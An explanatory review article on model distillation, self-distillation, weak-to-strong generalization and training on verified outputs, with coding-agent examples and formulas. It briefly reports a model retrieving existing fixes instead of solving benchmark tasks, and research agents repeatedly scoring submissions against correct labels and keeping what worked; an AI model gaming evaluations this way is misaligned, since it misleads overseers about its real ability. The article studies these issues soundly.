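# Distillation from frontier models versus training on rewards and real work records: can a student exceed its teacher?

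## What is distillation, and what counts as exceeding the teacher?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers first used it to get a small, cheap model that behaved much like a large, expensive one. They now also use it to give a model skills that a stronger model already has. Early students were slightly worse than their teachers. Whether a student can be better than its teacher depends on what else it learns from and on what counts as better.

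### From matching probabilities to copying text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, and credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version. Their starting point was that an image classifier assigns a probability to every label, including the wrong ones. Shown a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier puts almost all its probability on the right label, but it still rates "garbage truck" many times likelier than "carrot". Those ratios carry information about what resembles what, and the bare label "BMW" leaves it out. So Hinton and his co-authors trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. A confident teacher's wrong answers have probabilities close to zero, too small to influence training, so they first evened the probabilities out with a setting called temperature,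 $T$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. The temperature is usually 1, and a higher temperature spreads probability towards the unlikely labels.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits.

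At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) tried two versions of distillation on machine translation. In one, the student matched the teacher's probabilities at every word. In the other, the teacher translated the training sentences and the student trained on those translations as if they were the correct ones. The second version approximates matching the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences. Doing that exactly would mean adding up an exponential number of terms, so Kim and Rush used a single output that the teacher rated highly. The approximation worked well, and their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

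Most distillation of language models today descends from that second version. It amounts to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a model to predict the next token of given example texts. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of an online course on training language models, derives the link in a few lines. If $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $p$ the student's, the training loss splits in two:

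$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term depends only on the teacher. The second measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training can therefore lower the loss only by making the student a closer copy of the teacher. A perfect copy would get the same score as the teacher, so that score is the ceiling on pure imitation.

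"Distillation" now has a strict sense, which is matching the teacher's full probabilities, and a loose one, which is training a weaker model on text from a stronger one. Outsiders usually can't do the strict kind because companies that sell access to their models do not expose the information it needs, as the newsletter Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. The article adds that matching token by token also requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens, which favours models from one family. Loose distillation needs only the text, which often includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes training on such traces as a dominant low-cost route to specialised ability. Several providers now hide the traces, partly because they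 fear rivals will copy them.

### One bug, three sources of training

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows all-day events on the wrong date for anyone west of London. A developer gives the report to a coding agent, a language model connected to tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. Researchers often use tasks like this for testing because so many real ones exist. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 of them from 12 open-source Python projects. On average, the report was 195 words long, the codebase had 438,000 lines, and the engineer's fix changed about 33 lines.

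Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, divide issue resolution into stages: understanding the report, gathering relevant context, locating the fault, writing a patch and validating it. On the calendar bug, the agent might search for "all-day", open the wrong file, and then find a function that converts midnight from universal time to local time, which gives a time on the previous evening. It might then remove the conversion, run the tests, find that the change broke something else, and revise the patch. The agent's policy is the rule that selects each next token or command, here the model's probabilities. Its trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, commands and results. Because the model conditions every step on everything before it, small differences between runs grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*,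 recorded 60,000 trajectories and found that repeated runs on one task often diverge within the first few percent of tokens and end up following different strategies.

A student could learn from this bug in three ways.

The student learns to copy every token of the teacher's trajectory, including its decisions about which file to open, what to conclude from an error message and when to stop, as well as its detours and mistakes. Developers commonly sample several trajectories for each bug and keep those that pass the tests or satisfy a judge. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes this practice and proposes an improvement. Training on the teacher's trajectories is called off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student tries to fix the bug itself and the teacher scores each token of the attempt.

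The test result gives much less information. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the usual rule, under which an attempt succeeds only if the tests that expose the bug now pass and every test that passed before still passes. A program that decides correctness this way is a verifier. Its score is an environment reward because it depends on what the model's action did rather than on how closely the action resembles someone else's. Training a model on its own attempts with such a score is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A single pass or fail for thousands of tokens doesn't show which step went wrong, but a fix that no teacher would have written gets the full reward if it works.

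A student's benchmark score is a fair measure of its ability only if the tests are sound. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-Bench, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct fixes because they require details the task never mentioned. Others accept incomplete fixes. For example, a calendar test that checks only New York could pass a fix that fails for Tokyo.

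The third source is the record of how an engineer fixed the bug. The simplest record is the finished patch. Process data also includes the files the engineer opened, the first attempt, the reviewer's objection and the revision. Process supervision sounds similar but means grading a model's individual reasoning steps. Oderinwale, in *Automation's appetite for human traces*, defines process data as "capturing not just what experts produce but how they work". For example, Liao (2026), in *Work2Skill*, aligned screen recordings with mouse and keyboard events for 350 demonstrations of desktop tasks. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) encodes sessions in which developers' comments redirect a coding agent partway through.

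Records of real work can show things that no test checks. *Learning to Commit* (2026) uses "alien code" to mean patches that often work but clash with a project's style and reimplement its existing helper functions. A project's change history shows how its engineers avoid these problems. But the records mostly lack the reason for each step. Oderinwale argues that experts who try to explain their choices afterwards only partly reconstruct their reasons, and Liao notes that a demonstration mixes general rules of the workflow with details of one task.

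A developer can use more than one source. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) combined 68.6 billion tokens from engineers' proposed code changes with agent trajectories that had passed tests.

### Four meanings of "exceed"

In the simplest sense, a student exceeds its teacher when it has a higher average score on some set of tasks. The newsletter Interconnects gives an informal example. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time the company's flagship, ahead of the larger Opus, and the newsletter attributes much of this to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

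A student may also solve tasks that its teacher never solves. This is a different claim from having a higher average score, since an average doesn't show which tasks a model solved. When Jimenez and colleagues gave two models the files that needed editing, Claude 2 fixed 110 bugs and a much smaller model, fine-tuned on engineers' patches, fixed 91. Claude 2 fixed only 42% of those 91, so the smaller model fixed about 50 bugs that Claude 2 did not.

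A student might also exceed its teacher in only one narrow domain. For example, a student that has learned one firm's codebase might beat its teacher on that code and do worse everywhere else, which may be enough for the firm. Finally, a student may match its teacher's score with less computation, which was the original purpose of distillation. In the speech recognition experiment of Hinton and colleagues, one distilled model had the same word error rate, 10.7%, as the ten-model ensemble that taught it.

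Two measures help to separate higher averages from new abilities. The chance that one attempt succeeds is pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k attempts does is pass@k. Take ten bugs and two invented models:

| | Chance of fixing each bug | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% on eight bugs, 0% on two | 40% | 77.5% |
| Student | 90% on five bugs, 0% on five | 45% | 50% |

The student scores higher than the teacher when each model gets one try, but much lower when each gets five (pass@5). It has become more reliable on fewer bugs. If one of the five bugs the student fixes is one the teacher can never fix, the student has also gained an ability the teacher lacks, despite its lower pass@5.

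Real models do not come with known probabilities, so researchers estimate them from repeated attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard formula. With n attempts at a task, of which c succeed,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. If 3 of 10 attempts fix the calendar bug, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Their own model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one sample each, while 100 samples per problem brought the figure to 70.2%. A user gets the benefit of the higher figure only with some way to pick out the working sample, such as a set of tests.

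A high k is also needed to test a claim that the teacher never succeeds. A teacher that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After a hundred straight failures, that upper bound falls to about 3%.

A student can exceed its base model, the version before distillation, without exceeding its teacher. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts (k). This is evidence that the student learned new reasoning, but it doesn't show how the student compares with R1. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also reports results for the teacher. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the teacher solved 76.7% within 64 attempts, while the two prospective students solved 43.3% and 56.7% within 256.

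### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the student and teacher need the same tools. A model's scaffold, the software that connects it to files and commands, can affect the score more than the model does. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two coding models on the same 500 tasks in two scaffolds. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the first scaffold and 34.9% in the second, while DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and 34.4%. Devstral-2 therefore solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in the first scaffold but about the same number in the second, where DeepSWE-preview had trained. A student tested in the scaffold its developer trained it in has the same advantage over a teacher that did not train there. The machines that run the tasks can also differ. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in one evaluation because of infrastructure problems.

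Sampling settings and the number of attempts must match for the same reason. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview's score dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% when they lowered its temperature from 1 to 0, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed between 0.2 and 0. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that one of the Codex models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred. A shared temperature can therefore put one of the two models at a disadvantage, so testing both at several temperatures is safer.

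Models must not train on the test tasks or be able to look up the answers during the test. Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes, the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. With the project history sealed and internet access restricted, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap grew from 12 points to 19, so leaked answers can distort a comparison even when both models have access to them.

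The difference also has to be larger than chance would likely produce. Across the 60,000 trajectories, an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that many published improvements are only 2 to 3 points, and advises measuring the spread in one's own setting before calling such a difference real. Averaging repeated runs reduces the spread. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of ten has one of about 0.5, so a student's 3-point lead over its teacher is less likely to be due to chance.

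## How can imitation alone produce a better model than its source?

A student that copies one teacher perfectly gets that teacher's score. Training data usually has many sources, though, such as code from thousands of engineers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that under simple conditions, a student that imitates many sources can't score higher than the best of them. They also showed that if the student always gives its most likely answer, it can exceed its best source, which they call transcendence.

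### The average of the sources

Suppose that $k$ experts answer questions, and that $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. One expert, picked at random with equal chances, answers each training question. The student trains on an unlimited supply of these answers. A student that matches this data perfectly ends up with the average of the experts:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

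Now give each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $R(f)$ be the average reward of policy $f$ on the test questions. $R(f)$ adds up rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the reward of an average of policies is the average of their rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the student scores their average, 60%. It matches the best expert only if all three have the same score.

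The proof assumes that the student answers with exactly the probabilities it learned, and that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. It also assumes that the training data covers every kind of question in the test, and that the student fits this data perfectly. An imitator can beat its sources when one of these assumptions fails. (A developer can also filter the answers for correctness, or amplify the direction in which training changed the teacher, but both go beyond plain imitation.)

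### Choosing the likeliest answer

The easiest assumption to drop is that the student samples answers with the probabilities it learned. At a lower temperature $T$, the student gives an answer of learned probability $p$ with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, and near zero it almost always gives its most likely answer. If the student learned from many experts, this is the answer with the most support among them, so a low temperature works like a majority vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a student beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the most likely answer would beat that expert.

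An invented example shows when it would. A teacher is right 40% of the time on every question, but it makes two kinds of error:

| Share of questions | Right answer | Wrong answers | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | six, with 10% each | right |
| 30% | 40% | one, with 60% | wrong |

The teacher scores 40%, and so does a student that copies its probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the student is right 73% of the time on the first group of questions and 31% on the second, for a total of 60%. At a temperature near zero, it scores 70%, because it is always right on the first group, where the teacher's errors are scattered, and always wrong on the second, where they are systematic. The teacher's pass@5 would be 92%, but this student's would stay at 70% because it gives the same answer every time.

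If the teacher is a single model, this student has learned nothing that its teacher lacks, because the teacher also scores 70% when its temperature is lowered. The gain is real when the answers came from many people or models that make different mistakes, because none of them alone has the combined probabilities. It is also real when the source makes random errors that nobody can switch off, as a person does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues consider the extreme case of an expert who sometimes knows the answer and otherwise guesses at random. With unlimited data, a student of that expert is always right at a low enough temperature, even if the expert guesses nine times out of ten.

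When a model reasons before it answers, taking a vote (choosing the most common answer from many attempts) improves accuracy more than lowering the temperature does. A low temperature favors the likeliest token at each step, but many different reasoning traces can lead to the same answer, and only a vote counts them together. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, compared the two on 83 competition mathematics problems. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.0% per attempt at an ordinary temperature, 67.1% when it always chose the likeliest token, and 83.1% with a vote among 32 attempts.

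They then tried to train the result of the vote into the model, so that one attempt would do nearly as well as 32. Fine-tuning on solutions that reached the majority answer hardly helped, scoring 66.5% to 67.4% in two versions. Giving a frozen copy of the model one such solution, and using that copy to score every token of the student's own attempts, worked much better. This raised the score per attempt to 76.5% without giving either model the correct answers. With one attempt each, the student was clearly better than the original model, although the original still did better when it had 32 attempts and a vote.

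The gains followed the same pattern as the invented example. Across 1,493 results from several models and tests, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but had less than half the votes. It fell by 3.0 points where at least half the votes went to the same wrong answer, which happened in only 41 cases. In another 338 cases, the most common answer was wrong but had less than half the votes, and training raised accuracy slightly.

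Majority voting can't explain all of the improvement that Gkountouras and colleagues found. Concentrating probability on a model's existing answers can't correct a wrong majority or solve a problem that every attempt had failed. After training, however, the accuracy of the student's own majority vote rose from 83.1% to 85.5%, and its pass@32 rose from 85.5% to 90.4%, a gain of four problems out of 83. Pass@32 also rose by five problems on a harder set of 30, but fell slightly on graduate-level science questions. The student probably carried over something from the problems where the consensus was right, but these gains amount to only a few problems.

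### Chess players who blunder differently

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their theory on chess, which has good measures of skill. They trained one 50-million-parameter model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The games came from the website Lichess, whose archive for January to October 2023 contained about a billion games. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It never received the rules, the board position or the players' ratings.

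To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine. They had first measured each level's rating on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at all.

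The improvement came mostly from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and the low temperature raised the weakest model's average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%. The chance changed little in most positions but rose by more than five percentage points in some. This fits with how weak players often lose, which is by playing reasonably until they make a serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the sound move can still be the most common one.

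Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1500 is not just a 2000 player with added noise, whereas a 1000 player is roughly a noisy 1500 player. Better players may agree more, including on their mistakes. The researchers took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games and measured how much the players' moves varied. Moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. This supports the explanation, but it compares only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

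The vote is also often not a literal one, because after about the fifteenth move, usually no other player in the data has faced the same position. The model has to treat similar positions alike, and the theory does not cover that step. The researchers also say their results are evidence only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Selecting and combining what different sources know

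Experts often share mistakes, which a vote among them can't correct. But they also differ in how often they write about each subject. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the chess researchers, use this difference to extend the theory in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They call the removal of scattered errors skill denoising, and add two other ways a model can exceed its source, skill selection and skill generalisation.

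Skill selection drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If both write equally often about both fields, a perfect imitator also scores 70%. But if each writes 80% of the text about their own field, the imitator beats both experts at the ordinary temperature and with no vote, scoring 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

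For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s average reward on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the chance that an answer to $x$ in the data came from $a$. The condition means that the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who answers it. This is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. If the lawyer were better in both fields, mixing in the cryptographer's answers could only lower the score.

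To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. Every name was fictional, so the facts could not have been in a language model's earlier training data. The researchers then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, had them write short paragraphs, and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on those paragraphs.

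In the denoising experiments, each expert's errors were random and independent. A model trained on answers from 100 experts, each with 20% of the facts right, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts', as Proposition 1 requires.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert more knowledgeable about some clusters than others. They also varied how strongly the experts kept to subjects they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model was almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects. Software engineering is partly like this, because the people who maintain a project's date-handling code probably write most of its time zone fixes.

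Skill generalisation applies to questions that no single expert can answer. One expert may know who wrote a certain film, and another which prize that writer won. To say which prize the film's writer won, a model has to join the two facts. Abreu and her co-authors trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on 80,000 examples of joined facts in which one expert knew both. It learned nearly all the single facts, but answered only 34% of the questions that needed facts from different experts. A simple guessing strategy got 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the model's score to 37%.

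They had reason to expect that a model would learto combine facts. If it prefers simple solutions, it should do so once there are more joined facts to memorise than single facts to store and combine. The experiment had 80,000 joined facts and 54,500 single ones, which should have been enough unless combining facts is itself complex for the model, but accuracy was still low.

It rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step, the writer's name, before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because the model only has to recall two facts that some expert knew. Writing out intermediate steps may also help a student that learns from reasoning traces, by letting it combine knowledge from different sources one step at a time.

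### Copies of the same model

None of this explains how a student could beat a single teacher with the same design and the same training data. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, found that it often happens. They trained an image classifier in the usual way, then started an identical network from new random values and trained it to match the first one's probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the new network often made fewer errors:

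| Network (DenseNet) | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% |
| 90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% |
| 80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% |
| 80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% |

These students never saw the correct labels directly, yet they outperformed students that did. They still received the labels indirectly, because the teachers generally got every training image right, so copying them meant copying correct answers. The teachers made their errors on new images, where nothing forced the students to agree with them. Proposition 1 assumes that the student copies its teacher perfectly on every possible image, which these students had no way to do.

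Not every student benefited. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten categories, three of the eight students were slightly worse than their teachers. Using each student to teach the next gave inconsistent gains that levelled off after a few rounds. Two small language models improved only when they trained on the real text as well as the teacher's probabilities. Their teachers were far from perfect on their own training text, which may be why copying them was not enough.

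Part of the gain came from information in the teacher's probabilities about which categories look alike. When Furlanello and colleagues destroyed that information by shuffling the probabilities of the wrong labels, the first student's error rose from 16.95% to 17.84%, which was still better than the teacher's. So softer targets seem to help even without that information. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) later attributed the gains over repeated rounds mainly to teachers' predictions becoming less certain and more varied. Furlanello and colleagues got their lowest errors by averaging the predictions of several generations, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) questioned the method's practical value, finding that averaging networks trained independently from scratch worked better.

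In April 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple reported larger gains from a version of this idea in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had a language model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether any were correct. One model's score on a set of recent programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models they tried improved, some by only two or three points.

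Turning down the teacher's temperature eliminated the student's advantage in the invented example, but not in the experiment by Zhang, Bai and colleagues. They tested the original model at many temperatures, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

Their explanation is based on two kinds of position in a program, which they call locks and forks. At a lock, only one token is right, such as the name of a particular variable. At a fork, several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive function. Any single temperature setting is a compromise between the two. A low temperature prevents mistakes at locks but also stops the model from trying different approaches at forks, while a high temperature allows different approaches but also allows mistakes.

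A model can improve by imitating its own solutions if they are sampled differently from its ordinary output. The researchers sampled the solutions at a raised temperature and discarded unlikely tokens at each step. At a "lock", where only one token is right, this removes almost every other token. At a "fork", where several tokens are good, it keeps them and makes their probabilities more even. After training, the model makes fewer mistakes at locks, so the developer can sample it at a higher temperature and get more variety at forks. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Five attempts are too few to tell whether the original model could ever have solved those problems.

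In an extreme test, the researchers raised the temperature so far that about 62% of the training samples contained no code at all, and many of the rest turned into gibberish. The score still rose, to 48.1%. The training probably made the model's existing abilities easier to use, since such text could hardly have taught it new programming methods. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) adds a check to this training method and keeps only solutions that pass.

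### Weak teachers and strong students

A student can also bring abilities that its teacher never had. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

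$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a student at 75%, the result is 0.5.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size, and almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

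Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student should learn to copy its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, and recover nothing. The gain therefore depends on imperfect copying. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, because it had begun to learn the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones. The researchers improved the results further by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they differ from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

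The student's extra ability comes from its original training on vast amounts of text, where it learned most of what it needs. The teacher's weak labels mainly tell it which task to perform. Burns and his co-authors warn that their results may be too optimistic because that text already included examples of people doing similar tasks well. A model that must go beyond anything in its training text would have no such examples.

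*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) instead examines how differences in the two models' knowledge can let a student with 60% accuracy learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of the two would be right on 88% of questions, so a student that kept some of its own knowledge and learned the rest from its teacher could surpass the teacher. The potential gain is much smaller when both models make the same mistakes.

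Later work has closed more of the gap, at least in small experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to teach a 4-billion-parameter model which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97% in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

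Several of the agents' methods compare the weak teacher's labels with what the strong student model already represents. In one, the agents kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's own grouping of similar texts. Another treats each label as unreliable and estimates the true answer from both the label and the strong model's own prediction. Both methods give the student fewer of the teacher's mistakes to copy.

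The 97% probably overstates how well the methods work in general. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct labels, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that on other tasks the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, which was within the range of chance.

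## What changes when outputs are checked before training?

The students in the previous section mostly trained on whatever their sources produced, right or wrong, but developers can often check each output first. In rejection sampling, the teacher attempts every task several times, a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and the student trains only on the accepted ones. For the calendar bug, the teacher might write eight patches, and the developer would run the project's tests on each and fine-tune the student on the trajectories whose patches pass.

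### Copying only the successes

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the chance that the teacher produces trajectory $y$ on task $x$, and let $\rho(x)$ be its total chance of success on that task. A student that fits the accepted trajectories perfectly learns

$$\pi_+(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi(y \mid x)/\rho(x) & \text{if } y \text{ succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Keeping only the outputs that pass the check gives the teacher's distribution conditional on success. If the teacher fixes the calendar bug 30% of the time, passing patches have 30% of its probability, and dividing each one's probability by 0.3 brings their total to 100%. A perfect copy of the filtered teacher would fix this bug every time.

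Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that copying successes exactly can never lower the success rate. But the gain can be tiny when success depends on luck. In Russo's example, a policy picks equally often between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Both produce almost the same number of successes, so copying them raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better option would give 50.5%. Checking outputs with tests that pass or fail at random would shrink the gain in the same way.

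How much training data a task yields depends on how often the teacher solves it. With a success rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^8$:

| Teacher's success rate | At least one success in eight | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | 7.2 |
| 30% | 94% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

Easy tasks therefore dominate the training set unless the developer limits the number of trajectories per task. If the teacher never solves a task, the student gets no example of it to copy, though it might still solve the task by generalising from others.

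The verifier adds the new information in this process, because the teacher wrote both the good and the bad attempts and often can't distinguish them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra, and used it to generate 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate the model rated most likely met that standard on only 19.2%. An outside check could select the accurate candidates for training.

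### A model trained on its own accepted answers

If the verifier supplies the new information, the teacher and student can be the same model. This idea comes from expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method in which a fast "apprentice" imitates a slower "expert" and replaces it after improving. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to language models in *STaR*. They gave a 6-billion-parameter model ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, used the fine-tuned model to generate a new training set, and repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising. The final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

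The loop stalls when the model stops solving new training questions, because failures provide no examples. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each question it had failed, asked for reasoning that led there, and then removed the hint from the training example. This adds harder questions to the training data, but the reasoning may only justify an answer the model could not have found itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which such reasoning made distillation less effective even though the answers were correct. Training on a model's own correct answers can also damage its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, according to *EpiCaR* (2026).

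Expert iteration is closely related to RLVR. Russo shows that training a model to copy its own successful attempts becomes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, if fresh attempts are collected after every training step. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), three rounds of expert iteration with 64 attempts per mathematics problem consistently did worse than PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, though the models had only 150 million parameters.

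In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) tested self-training on plans for rearranging stacks of blocks after an unexpected change. The model, Qwen3-14B, can answer immediately or reason at length first. With reasoning on, it attempted each of 32 tasks up to eight times, and an independently written program accepted at least one plan for 24 of them. Salas then fine-tuned the same model to produce those 24 plans without the reasoning.

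On 80 new tasks, the immediate mode produced one valid plan before training and 57 afterwards. The reasoning mode, which had written the training plans, solved 30. The student therefore beat its teacher when each had one attempt, although Salas had not planned that comparison in advance. The student's 71% success rate is close to the 75% of training tasks that the reasoning mode solved within eight attempts, so training seems to have taught the student to do in one fast attempt what took its teacher several slow ones. In eight more training runs with different random seeds, the student solved between 45 and 70 of the 80 tasks, so the gain was not a fluke of one run.

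It is less clear how much of this improvement the verifier caused. Salas also trained models on plans that Qwen had selected without seeing the verifier's decisions. In the first run, the model trained on the verifier's selection solved 102 of 160 tasks, and the one trained on Qwen's selection solved 69. Over eight further runs, the advantage varied widely and clearly reversed once. The overall difference was consistent with chance (p = 0.37).

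But this was a weak test of verification. Both methods selected plans for the same 24 tasks, which were included only because the verifier had found a valid plan for each. Only 11 of the tasks had more than one plan, and 20 of Qwen's 24 selections were valid, so the experiment compared entirely correct training data with mostly correct data. Much of the gain in both cases probably came from teaching the immediate mode what the reasoning mode could already do.

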